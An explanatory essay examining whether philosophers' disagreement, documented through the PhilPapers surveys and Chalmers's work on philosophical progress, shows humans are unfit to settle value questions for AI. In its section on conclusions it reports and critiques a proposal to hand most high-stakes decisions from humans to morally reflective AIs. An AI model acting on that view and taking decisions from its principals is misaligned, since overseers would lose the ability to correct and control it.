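# What philosophers' persistent disagreement shows about human competence to settle value questions for AI

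## The argument from disagreement, step by step

Professional philosophers disagree about most of the central questions in philosophy, including which beings matter morally, what makes a life go well and how a rational agent should choose. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or would want on reflection, treat this disagreement as evidence about human judgement more widely. They reason that if people who study these questions for a living cannot agree on the answers, the people who direct advanced AI will probably answer them badly too.

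In an imagined case, a company uses an AI system to test its products on simulated customers. Each customer is a detailed program with a memory, preferences and internal states that work much like human frustration and distress. The system plans to run ten million of them and delete each one when its trial ends. It first asks the company whether the interests of these digital minds matter and, if so, how much it should spend to spare them. The managers have never thought about this, so they consult philosophers. Some say that a program cannot feel anything. Others say that the right sort of program could suffer as an animal does, and that creating ten million short, unpleasant lives would be a grave wrong. A few doubt that the question has an answer.

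Although the company is invented, experts do disagree about AI consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* describes one scientific theory, integrated information theory, on which some present AI systems are already slightly conscious. It also reports that the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence in AI consciousness within a decade. According to the blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 39% of respondents to the 2020 survey of the profession counted future AI systems among conscious beings. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe that survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. The developer Anthropic states in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, that it is unsure whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. This admission made the headline of Nolan's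 (2026) report on the text, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*.

### Principals, value questions and two kinds of alignment

A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions or judgements an AI system should follow. In the example, the principal is the company. Anthropic uses the word in nearly the same sense, and its models' principals are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the users who talk to them. It distinguishes principals from parties whose interests the model should weigh without following their instructions. The simulated customers would be among those parties, if they have interests at all.

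A *value question* is a question about what is good, what is right or who owes what to whom. The term also covers questions about the mind and rational choice when the answers to those questions depend on them. The company faces both kinds, since it needs to know whether its simulated customers feel anything and what it would owe them if they did.

*Philosophical competence* is the ability to reach correct or well-founded answers to philosophical questions and to tell good arguments from bad ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety, applies the term in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* to both AI systems and a civilisation as a whole. A philosopher can assess arguments well and still reach a wrong answer, just as a judge can weigh every argument in a trial soundly and still convict an innocent person because the evidence was misleading.

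The distinction between narrow and ambitious alignment goes back to *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which treats the two as ends of a spectrum. *Ambitious alignment* means making an AI pursue a full account of what is good, or of what people would want on reflection. In Christiano's illustration, such an AI could carry on with a person's goals after that person died or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the sort of civilisation people would want. *Narrow alignment* means making an AI do what its principals want on the tasks they give it, while leaving large value questions to them. Such an AI learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, but it does not look for a surprising new way to achieve that person's deepest aims. *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow approach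 a little differently, as seeking the wanted behaviour in one domain without expecting it to carry over to novel situations.

Both ambitious and narrow alignment require somebody to reason well about values. Under ambitious alignment, the AI must reach a view on questions such as whether adding happy people to the world makes it better. Its builders must either supply that view or choose a method for reaching one and judge whether the method is sound. Christiano lists population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them, among the subjects the ambitious approach has to address, as well as the question of which creatures to care about. Under narrow alignment, the AI hands such decisions back to its principals and carries out what they say. Christiano defends the narrow approach partly because it can give people more time. An AI can help people stay in control,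 gain resources and better understand what they want without guessing at cases where human intuitions conflict. It could even treat as valuable whatever a person would judge valuable after long deliberation, and help remove mistakes along the way. But Christiano means mistakes that run against the person's own short-term objectives as they deliberate, and someone who carefully follows a bad argument to its end may make no such mistake.

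### The six premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Philosophers disagree persistently on value questions.
2. So many philosophers hold wrong answers to them.
3. The cause is weak philosophical competence, and not something harmless.
4. The people who direct AI do no better than philosophers.
5. AI systems will put value questions to these people with much at stake.
6. Help from AI will not repair the weakness.

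Writers have mostly used only parts of the argument. According to *Nick Bostrom*, an older encyclopedia article on the philosopher, Bostrom moved from premise 1 to premise 2 when he warned against basing a machine's prime directive on human knowledge, on the grounds that the lack of agreement among philosophers indicates that most of them are wrong. Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* draws mainly on the later premises. It holds that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering philosophical questions that are hard for humans. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), covers several steps in two sentences. It argues that most of the future's possible value depends on ethical questions that philosophers have spent their lives on without agreeing, and that people seem unlikely to solve them on their own.

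### What each premise needs

Disagreement supports premise 1 only if it is about substance rather than words, lasts after the parties have heard each other's arguments, and concerns relevant questions. A lasting dispute over whether numbers exist would show little about how the company should treat its simulated customers, unless philosophers' performance on one kind of question predicts their performance on the other.

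The step to premise 2 assumes that one of the competing answers is correct. If 60% of philosophers answer yes to a question, 40% answer no, and one of the two answers is correct, then at least 40% are wrong. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, doubts that one answer is always correct. He suggests that whether medical experiments on pigs are permissible may have no single right answer, because people can extend their existing moral practices to that case in several ways and nothing outside those practices determines which way is right. Two philosophers could then disagree without either being wrong. A weaker version of the premise would still hold, since a person can be wrong about what they themselves would endorse on fuller reflection, but counting who disagrees with whom does not measure that kind of mistake.

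The argument depends most on premise 3, whose defender has to show that weak competence explains the disagreement better than the alternatives do. The evidence on these questions may be too thin for anyone to settle them. Reasonable people may start from different intuitions, or philosophy may look stuck because a question stops counting as philosophy once somebody answers it. These explanations spare the philosophers' reputation but don't help the company, since thin evidence leaves it just as ignorant about its ten million customers as bad reasoning would. The remedy would differ, though, because better evidence or more time might help people who already reason well, while poor reasoners could misuse both.

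The usual reason for premise 4 is that philosophers are the best case, so if years of training do not ensure right answers, people without that training will hardly do better. This assumes that the training helps, or at least does no harm. It also assumes that principals face the same task that divides philosophers, which they may not. The company needs a workable rule for one set of programs, which is a smaller task than producing a theory of consciousness, and people who reject each other's theories can sometimes accept the same rule. But company managers work under deadlines and commercial pressure that philosophers in a seminar do not face. Since a principal may be a body as well as a person, the premise also has to cover committees and governments that can take advice.

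Premise 5 claims that such questions will arise, that they will reach human principals and that wrong answers will have serious consequences. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, accepts that the questions will arise but gives reasons to doubt that humans will always get to answer them. The situation may be too complicated for humans to understand, or there may be no time to ask. The AI's wording may also decide the reply. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people may foresee that one presentation of a dilemma will draw answer A and another answer B, so choosing how to ask already involves the disputed question. Humans would then have to exercise their competence earlier, when they decide how to train the AI and which examples of good reasoning to train it on.

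Carlsmith points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results. Errors threaten the whole future only when they set it more permanently on a wrong path, which he suggests could happen through early decisions about space colonisation or global governance. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published a similar worry about digital minds, since there could be vast numbers of them and decisions made in the coming decades could have lasting effects. Bentham's Bulldog roughly estimates the stakes using an example from population ethics. On the view called totalism, more total welfare is always better. On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare passes some threshold. He estimates that a future that is ideal by critical-level standards might hold about 1% of the value that totalists think possible, while the totalists'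 ideal might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards if it contained enough lives below the threshold. The figure is a guess, and it assumes that somebody will optimise the future for one theory or the other. Still, the example shows why a disagreement that does little harm in a journal could do great harm if it affects the instructions given to a very capable machine.

Premise 6 could be true for either of two reasons. The first is that AI systems might be poor philosophers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that the biggest difficulty is that nobody can generally verify the answers to philosophical questions, so it is unclear how an AI would come to know them. The second is that AI systems might become excellent philosophers, but the humans they advise might ignore them or be unable to tell their sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. Bentham's Bulldog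 also claims, however, that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which counts against the second reason. If so, even weak reasoners could gain from a strong adviser, and a defender of premise 6 would have to show that they would gain too little or too late.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

A reader who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, if the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26% chance. But the argument can support conclusions of very different strength, and the weakest does not need all six premises.

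The mildest conclusion is that principals should be cautious, holding their answers to value questions provisionally and preferring steps they can undo. The company could run fewer customers, leave out the states that resemble distress and store the programs instead of deleting them. This conclusion follows if the question is open, a wrong answer would matter and the managers have no special insight that the philosophers lack. It doesn't depend on why philosophers disagree, so it doesn't need premise 3. It doesn't need premise 6 either. Anthropic takes a similar view of the arrival of powerful AI as a whole. It thinks humanity doesn't have to get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

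A stronger conclusion is that nobody should settle such questions now. This requires some reason to expect better judges later, which is hard to reconcile with premise 6. If nothing will ever repair the weakness, waiting brings no better answer. Waiting also has a drawback, because the company must do something with its simulation in the meantime, and whatever it does will treat the customers as if they counted or as if they did not. Carlsmith reaches a version of this conclusion without taking a low view of human competence. He writes that a good future probably does need right answers about consciousness and about which beings matter in their own right. But he thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and do not yet need those answers or even a settled procedure for finding them.

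The strongest conclusion is that humans should not keep these decisions at all. The idea goes back to Bostrom (2006), who remarked in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking. Bentham's Bulldog argues for the conclusion explicitly. He would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response, once people have strong evidence that these AIs are aligned and have tested them on smaller decisions. Philosophers' disagreement is only part of his case, since he also expects AIs to be more virtuous and much faster than people.

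So far as the conclusion rests on disagreement, it needs all six premises and a particular reading of the last. Taking the decision away from humans gains nothing if AIs are poor philosophers, so the AIs must philosophise well while humans make bad use of their advice. Somebody also has to check that the AIs are that good before the handover. One check that Bentham's Bulldog proposes is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs surpass the best humans. That check depends on philosophers' ability to tell good arguments from bad, which is weak according to premise 3. He can answer that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. But the better humans are at recognising it, the less clear it is why they could not take the AIs' advice and keep the decision. His remaining reason is mostly that people might hear the right answer and not care enough to act on it. That may be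 true, but philosophers' disagreements are not evidence for it.

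## What the PhilPapers surveys asked and found

Two surveys supply most of the evidence for the first premise, that philosophers disagree persistently on value questions. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, ran one in November 2009 and the other in 2020. The surveys cover subjects from God to free will, including several that would matter to the company with its ten million simulated customers. Philosophers are split almost evenly on some of these questions, while on others four in five give the same answer.

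### How the surveys worked

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) describes the first survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Sixty-two departments were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Most of the 99 departments qualified through their score in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks graduate programmes. The survey was open to anyone, and more than 2,000 other people took it, but the main figures exclude them.

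Each of the 30 questions offered two to four answers with short labels, such as theism or atheism. Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it. They could also reject all the answers, accept more than one, call the question too unclear to answer, deny that it had a true answer, or say that they were undecided or did not know the issue well enough.

Published figures usually combine people who accept a view with those who only lean toward it, which hides how tentative many of the answers were. Deontology is the view that some duties bind us even when breaking them would have better results. In 2009, 25.9% of respondents favoured it, but only 9.9% accepted it outright. Outright acceptance of the three ethical theories on offer came to about 25% of respondents in total, compared with 62% for atheism. Leaning toward a false theory is still a mistake, but a less serious one than being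 sure of it.

For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited a broader group of 7,685 philosophers. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular faculty of every department that had at least four members and offered an undergraduate degree. Elsewhere, they invited philosophers who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone got the same 40 main questions and a random ten of 60 further ones, and could then choose to answer the other 50. Just over half, 925 people, answered all 100.

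The 2020 survey also made it easier to endorse several answers to one question, so its results include two kinds of figures. The *inclusive* figure for an answer counts everyone who accepts or leans toward it, while the *exclusive* figure leaves out those who also favour another answer. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, received 37.0% on the inclusive count and 25.0% on the exclusive one. The figures differ because about 15% of respondents combined ethical theories. The inclusive count can therefore list two philosophers under rival theories even when they agree on a mixture of both.

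### The answers to value questions

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Consequentialists, the rivals of deontologists and virtue ethicists, judge acts by their outcomes. On well-being, hedonists think a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences, and desire theorists think it goes well if the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

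In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The mind uploading question is whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain.

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, a predictor with an excellent record has prepared two boxes. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player can take the closed box alone or both boxes. One-boxers argue from the average payoffs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000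 + $1,000 = $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the player's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and whatever it holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The problem bears on value questions because two people can agree completely about what is good and still disagree about which choice best promotes it.

The table gives the 2020 results. It leaves out respondents who skipped a question or said they did not know the issue well enough. For Newcomb's problem, they made up about 40% of the total. A dash means the exclusive figures differ from the inclusive ones by less than three points or do not apply.

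| Question | Accept or lean toward (%), inclusive | Exclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 62.1; anti-realism 26.1; other 11.8 | – |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.0; deontology 32.1; consequentialism 30.6; other 18.2 | virtue ethics 25.0; deontology 19.7; consequentialism 21.4 |
| Well-being | objective list 53.2; desire satisfaction 18.6; hedonism 12.7; other 20.1 | objective list 49.9; desire satisfaction 15.1; hedonism 10.1 |
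| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible 48.0; only animal products permissible 26.5; neither permissible 18.4; other 9.9 | – |
| Trolley problem | switch 63.4; don't switch 13.3; other 23.4 | – |
| Footbridge | push 22.0; don't push 56.0; other 22.0 | – |
| Newcomb's problem | one box 31.2; two boxes 39.0; other 30.2 | – |
| Mind uploading | survival 27.5; death 54.2; other 18.4 | – |
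| Are some current AI systems conscious? | yes 3.4; no 82.4 | – |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | yes 39.2; no 26.8 | – |
| First-trimester abortion | permissible 81.7; impermissible 13.1; other 5.4 | – |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75.1; permissible 17.7; other 7.1 | – |
| Human genetic engineering | permissible 64.2; impermissible 19.5; other 16.1 | – |

The majority for moral realism includes philosophers who disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. A separate question about what morality is had five possible answers. The most popular, chosen by only 31.6%, was naturalist realism, which treats moral facts as part of the natural world. Another 26.6% chose non-naturalism, which treats them as a distinct kind of fact.

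About a third of respondents neither affirmed nor denied that some future AI systems will be conscious. Respondents were just as divided over theories of consciousness. Functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do and so allows for conscious machines, had the most support at 33.0%, followed by dualism at 22.0%. If the company asked these respondents whether its simulated customers could suffer, some would say yes, a sizeable minority would say no, and many of the rest would give no firm answer.

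A clear answer about consciousness also would not settle what the company should do. Of the respondents, 89% think that cats are conscious, while 65% think that fish are and 15% think that they are not. Yet 48% say that eating both animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances. Many philosophers evidently accept that a creature is conscious but still disagree about what people may do to it.

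### Cases and theories

The last three rows of the table suggest that philosophers agree more about cases than about theories. More than four in five think early abortion is permissible and three in four reject capital punishment, while no theory of right action has more than 37% support. In another thought experiment that fits this pattern, 76.9% of respondents would refuse to enter a machine that would give them whatever experiences they liked.

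People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Of the three theories in the survey, deontology gives the most obvious reason not to push the man off the footbridge. But 56% of respondents would not push him and only 32% favour deontology, so at least 24% reject pushing without being deontologists. This is encouraging for a company that needs people to agree on a rule but not on the theory behind it.

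There are three reasons not to make too much of the pattern. First, a question with two answers is more likely to produce a large majority than one with three, such as the question on normative ethics. Second, theoretical questions with two answers also produced fairly large majorities. For instance, 69.3% of respondents favoured cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false. Third, some practical questions split respondents almost evenly. On eating animals, a choice most people make every day, 48.0% thought it permissible and 44.9% thought it wrong, counting both those who rule out only meat and those who also rule out animal products.

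Agreement on a case may also reflect who becomes a philosopher. In the 2020 data, belief in God correlates at −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible, one of the strongest correlations in the survey. Only 18.9% of respondents were theists. A profession with more theists would probably have been more divided over abortion, even if its members reasoned just as well.

The order of the questions also affected some verdicts on cases. The 2020 survey randomized the order, so some people saw the footbridge case before the trolley case and others saw it after. Excluding "other" answers, 67.1% of those who would not push the man chose to switch the trolley if they saw the footbridge case first, compared with 83.6% if they saw it second. The order has no bearing on whether someone ought to switch the trolley, but the effect was unusual. Bourget and Chalmers had chosen nine more pairs of related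 questions in advance, and none showed a significant order effect after they corrected for the number of tests. A search of every possible pair found only one other strong result, between two questions with no obvious connection, and it may have been chance.

The number of disagreements is also a poor guide to how many separate errors there might be, because answers to different questions are partly correlated. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers found that seven underlying factors accounted for 43% of the variation in the answers. One factor linked theism, the rejection of physicalism about the mind, and belief in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out. Two philosophers who disagree about naturalism, roughly the view that the natural world is all there is, may therefore disagree on half a dozen questions for that one reason. But in 2020 the ten most informative answers together explained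 only about 12% of the variation in all the others, so most disagreements do not follow from a few major ones.

### What changed in eleven years

Premise 1 requires the disagreement to last, and the second survey helps test this because it repeated all 30 questions from the first. To compare similar groups, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers from 100 comparable departments in 2020, using only exclusive figures.

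They measured change by the *swing*, which is the change in an answer's relative strength between the two surveys. Relative strength is the share of people who choose only that answer, minus the average share across all the answers offered. In 2009, 51.6% favoured classical logic, the standard system, and 15.4% favoured a non-classical one. The average was 33.5%, so non-classical logic had a relative strength of 15.4 − 33.5 = −18.1. By 2020 the shares were 39.8% and 17.0%, the average was 28.4%, and the relative strength was −11.4. That is a swing of 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, although its own share rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the movement came from people who left classical logic for "other" answers.

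This was the second-largest swing in the survey. The largest, 7.5 points, was away from invariantism, the view that the standard for knowing something is the same in every conversation. The rival view, contextualism, gained 5.1 points. Among the questions about value, the biggest change was a swing of 4.4 points toward the view that a person can sincerely judge an act right without feeling any motivation to do it. Moral realism gained 2.7 points, and refusing to switch the trolley gained 3.1. Answers to Newcomb's problem swung only half a point, toward taking both boxes. The profession was about as divided on normative ethics as it had been eleven years earlier, with none of the three ethical theories gaining or losing as much as two points.

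Some of the philosophers who answered in 2009 answered again in 2020, so the same people's answers can also be compared over time. Most net swings in this group were under 2%. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but it is weaker support than it seems, because opposite changes cancel out. If twenty people abandon consequentialism for deontology and another twenty go the other way, the swing is zero even though forty people have changed their minds.

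Many of the larger shifts among the same people were on ethics. They moved 5.9 points toward not switching the trolley, 4.4 toward virtue ethics and 4.0 away from consequentialism. The balance of opinion in a department can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older members retire and younger ones arrive. Age mattered most on the question of eating animals, where younger respondents in 2020 were more likely to favour veganism and less likely to think eating meat permissible. If that difference is generational and lasts as they grow older, philosophers' opinion on eating animals will shift even if individuals keep their views.

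### Whether specialists agree more

If training and long study lead people to the right answer, we might expect philosophers who specialise in a question to agree about it more than their colleagues do. The 2020 survey compared the two groups after removing "other" responses. The table shows some differences that bear on value questions. One concerns the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The question is whether the whole system understands Chinese.

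| Answer (speciality) | Specialists (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one box (decision theory) | 22.7 | 46.1 |
| Normative ethics: deontology (normative ethics) | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| Trolley: switch (normative ethics) | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| Footbridge: push (normative ethics) | 24.2 | 29.4 |
| Eating animals and animal products: both permissible (applied ethics) | 40.6 | 55.1 |
| Mind uploading: survival (philosophy of mind) | 39.2 | 31.9 |
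| Chinese room: understands (philosophy of cognitive science) | 40.2 | 18.9 |

Newcomb's problem is the strongest example of agreement among specialists. Roughly three in four decision theorists would take both boxes, while other philosophers split almost evenly. The group is small, with only 31 respondents in 2009 listing decision theory as a speciality. Ethicists also agree with one another slightly more than other philosophers do on the trolley and footbridge cases. They favour deontology over other ethical theories more often than other philosophers do, but it still lacks a majority among them.

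On other questions, specialists are more divided than non-specialists. A large majority of non-specialists deny that the Chinese room understands anything, while philosophers of cognitive science split 60 to 40. Philosophers of mind are more evenly split on uploading than their colleagues. Logicians favour classical logic by only 54% to 46%, compared with 73% to 27% among other respondents. Specialists may have met objections that others have not.

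Applied ethicists are about as divided over eating animals as other philosophers, but most of them oppose it, while other philosophers lean towards accepting it. The difference is greater for philosophers of religion, some 78% of whom are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. They may have studied the arguments for God and found them convincing, but religious people are also more likely to choose that field, so the agreement may have come before the study. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot show whether specializing changes philosophers' views or their views lead them to specialize. Nor can the data show whether specialists are more often right. The same doubt applies to decision theorists, who may have absorbed the case for two boxes from their teachers.

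In the 2009 survey, specialists were also more likely than non-specialists to decline to choose between the answers offered (15.4% of the time versus 12.2%), for example by accepting both or calling the question unclear. In political philosophy, a third of the specialists would not choose between communitarianism, egalitarianism and libertarianism. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that such debates may need finer distinctions.

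### What philosophers believe about their colleagues

Alongside the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a *metasurvey*, in which philosophers guessed how their colleagues would answer. It was harder work, and only 216 of the invited philosophers completed it. With "other" answers removed, the guesses were off by an average of about 15 percentage points. On a question with two answers, an error of that size would mean guessing an even split when the actual split was 65 to 35.

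In 16 of the 30 cases, respondents correctly predicted the leading view but underestimated its lead by at least four points. They expected 52.9% of their colleagues to be moral realists, but 67.0% were. They expected 70.5% to switch the trolley, and 89.9% did. They also wrongly expected consequentialism to be more popular than deontology. On Newcomb's problem they were almost exactly right, predicting that 60.0% would choose two boxes when 59.6% did.

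Philosophers therefore seem to think their profession more divided than it is. Guessing may explain part of this, since people who are unsure tend to keep their estimates near the middle, which understates any large majority. Respondents generally did not overestimate the popularity of their own views, and if anything slightly underestimated it. These mistakes are about colleagues rather than philosophy, but they can affect how philosophers argue. A writer who wrongly thinks a view is unpopular may leave out a good argument that depends on it.

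In the 2020 survey, philosophers answered questions about their own field. On whether there is any philosophical knowledge, 56.2% said there is a lot, 32.5% a little and only 3.6% none. Fewer saw a lot of philosophical progress (41.7%), while 46.6% saw a little. And 70.2% held that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, two philosophers who have read the same arguments can both reason well and reach opposite conclusions, though at least one of them may still be wrong.

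### Limits of the surveys

Both surveys cover one part of world philosophy. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style dominant in English-speaking departments, and 113 in the continental tradition. More than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that were both familiar to most respondents and suited to multiple choice. They accept that they could have done more to reflect the variety of philosophy. A wider survey might have found more disagreement, or agreement on questions that analytic philosophers rarely ask.

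The short labels also make the answers hard to interpret. In 2009 nearly one respondent in ten called the choice between naturalism and non-naturalism too unclear to answer. Because people may understand "naturalism" differently, two respondents may give the same answer while holding different views, or opposite answers while disagreeing only about the word. Bourget and Chalmers defended the labels by arguing that longer descriptions would introduce their own ambiguities and that people would report the results under short labels anyway. Both points are fair, but we still don't know how much of the measured disagreement is about substance, as premise 1 requires.

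It also matters who chose to answer. In 2020 men were overrepresented among respondents, as were specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, which study what exists and what people can know. The editors of the survey corrected for this by giving more weight to groups that had answered too rarely. Few results moved by more than three points. Support for switching the trolley fell from 61.7% to 58.6%, and virtue ethics rose from 36.1% to 38.3%. (Both starting figures are lower than those in the table because they count people who skipped the question.)

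The 60 additional questions were also subject to what Bourget and Chalmers call enthusiast bias. People who went on past their required 50 questions were more often male and analytic than those who stopped. To correct for this, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at answers to required questions, which the survey had assigned at random. This made little difference to the value questions. The share who expect some future AI systems to be conscious went from 36.8% to 37.9%, and then to 35.2% after a second correction, for gender and speciality. Across the whole survey, that second correction moved only two results by more than five points. The larger change was a drop of almost ten points in the share who think true contradictions are impossible.

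Such corrections can adjust only for measured traits, and 77% of the people invited did not finish the survey. If only half of those people were moral realists, the share in the whole target group would be about 53% instead of 62%. The survey is much stronger evidence that philosophers disagree than of exactly how much they disagree. It found 558 philosophers who favour deontology and 532 who favour consequentialism, and reweighting their answers would not produce a consensus.

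Neither survey asked about population ethics or about what people would owe to a conscious machine, which are among the questions that matter most for AI. The answers on AI consciousness date from autumn 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, when "current AI systems" were much simpler than today's. PhilPapers describes the 2020 survey as its most recent, and no later edition has been found. Smaller studies continue. Nadelhoffer's *How Different Are Philosophers?* reports some evidence that philosophers as a group respond to thought experiments differently from the public. In July 2026, Bauer (2026) publicised a five-minute study of philosophers' intuitions by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe, but it covers only a handful of thought experiments and can't replace a survey of the whole field.

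## How much progress philosophy has made

The two PhilPapers surveys were only eleven years apart, and a question that stays open for a decade may still be settled within a century. If earlier philosophers settled most of what once divided them, today's disputes may be settled in time too. The company with the simulated customers would then have some reason to expect an answer if it could wait.

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who ran the surveys, finds the longer record disappointing. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he accepts that philosophy makes progress but argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions.

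### Chalmers's measure and evidence

The big questions of a period are those that philosophers of the time would have put on a short list, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether we have free will and what the fundamental principles of morality are. *Collective convergence* is growth over time in the share of a field that agrees on an answer. Chalmers looks for it on questions that were big at the start of the period. Today's big questions would show little agreement in any field, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big. Convergence is *large* if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

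Chalmers leaves the exact measure of agreement open but suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is how often pairs of respondents disagree and De is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose philosophers split 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, and a century later they split 80 to 20. A random pair would disagree 48% of the time at first (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 32% later (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If pairs would disagree half the time by chance, alpha would rise from 0.04 to 0.36.

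His argument has two premises.

1. Philosophers have not converged on their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If philosophers have not converged that much, they have not converged that much on the truth.

The second premise could be false, though it looks trivial, because the standard comes from the sciences. If scientists had mostly converged on false theories while philosophers moved modestly toward true ones, philosophers could have made more progress toward the truth than scientists despite agreeing less. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, and few people would defend philosophy this way.

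The first premise needs evidence about change over time, which is hard to find. Chalmers points out that in the 2009 survey the leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. But that survey shows opinion at only one time, and he says a proper test would need surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, and similar surveys of mathematicians and scientists.

David Chalmers compares two lists of problems to judge how much progress philosophy has made. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction that asks, among other things, whether we can know that matter exists. According to Chalmers, philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close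 on almost none.

The two lists are not equivalent. Hilbert was choosing research problems for mathematicians, many of them precise enough for a proof to settle, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that philosophers had already failed to settle after centuries of work. A fairer comparison would use the questions that philosophers in 1912 expected to answer soon.

Some questions may also have left the list because philosophers came to agree on them. Chalmers's example is whether all people are equal, which is as important a value question as any in the surveys. He adds that philosophers' agreement on it reflects a wider change in society, so it is hard to say how much philosophical argument contributed. The example still shows that lasting agreement on a value question is possible.

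### Stronger pessimism

Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician whom Chalmers quotes at length, is gloomier. He says that philosophers agree on almost no theses, and that the few they do agree on only reject some view. Physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject, but they have a large body of settled theory behind it. Van Inwagen writes that in philosophy the frontier is "pretty much the whole of it".

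He suspects that people are not clever enough to answer the big questions. If we were far above the level of intelligence they require, we would have made more progress by now, and it would be a coincidence if we were exactly at that level, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just clever enough for science and mathematics, so the coincidence may be less surprising. Even if one threshold of intelligence opens up a very wide range of questions, he thinks we don't know whether philosophical questions are among them.

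Dellsén, Lawler and Norton (2022) note in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that pessimists such as Eric Dietrich, who wrote *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, often appeal to disagreement. They also cite Dietrich for a related worry, that philosophical theories, unlike scientific ones, rarely fall completely out of favour. In the 2020 survey, 38.4% of respondents still favoured Platonism about abstract objects, roughly the view that things such as numbers exist outside space and time. But a theory might also last for more than two thousand years because it is true.

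### A question that philosophers say they have settled

Philosophers often cite Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples as proof that they can settle something. Gettier challenged the well-known analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, which holds that you know something if you believe it, it is true and you have good reason to believe it. In a simple case of the same kind, a woman looks at a station clock that shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, and the clock has always been reliable, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time.

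In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers names Gettier's article, which refutes the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, as a rare example of one that suddenly convinced everybody. But in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 23.6% of respondents still accepted or leaned toward that analysis, while 32.2% favoured some other analysis and 30.6% thought that knowledge has none. Some of the 23.6% may have a strict idea of justification, on which a belief based on a stopped clock is not justified.

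The example partly supports van Inwagen and Dietrich, since the claim philosophers mostly agree on is a negative one and the rejected theory still has supporters. But it is hard to see how Dietrich's title could be literally true. Anyone who defends the old analysis now has to account for the clock case, which is an improvement on not having noticed the problem.

### The progress that Chalmers grants

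Chalmers thinks philosophy has made plenty of progress on small questions, such as rejecting the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and he allows for some progress on the big ones. On an optimistic guess, 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. This assumes that the drift toward atheism and physicalism was toward the truth, which theists and dualists would deny. Particular people or schools may also have found the right answers without persuading anyone else.

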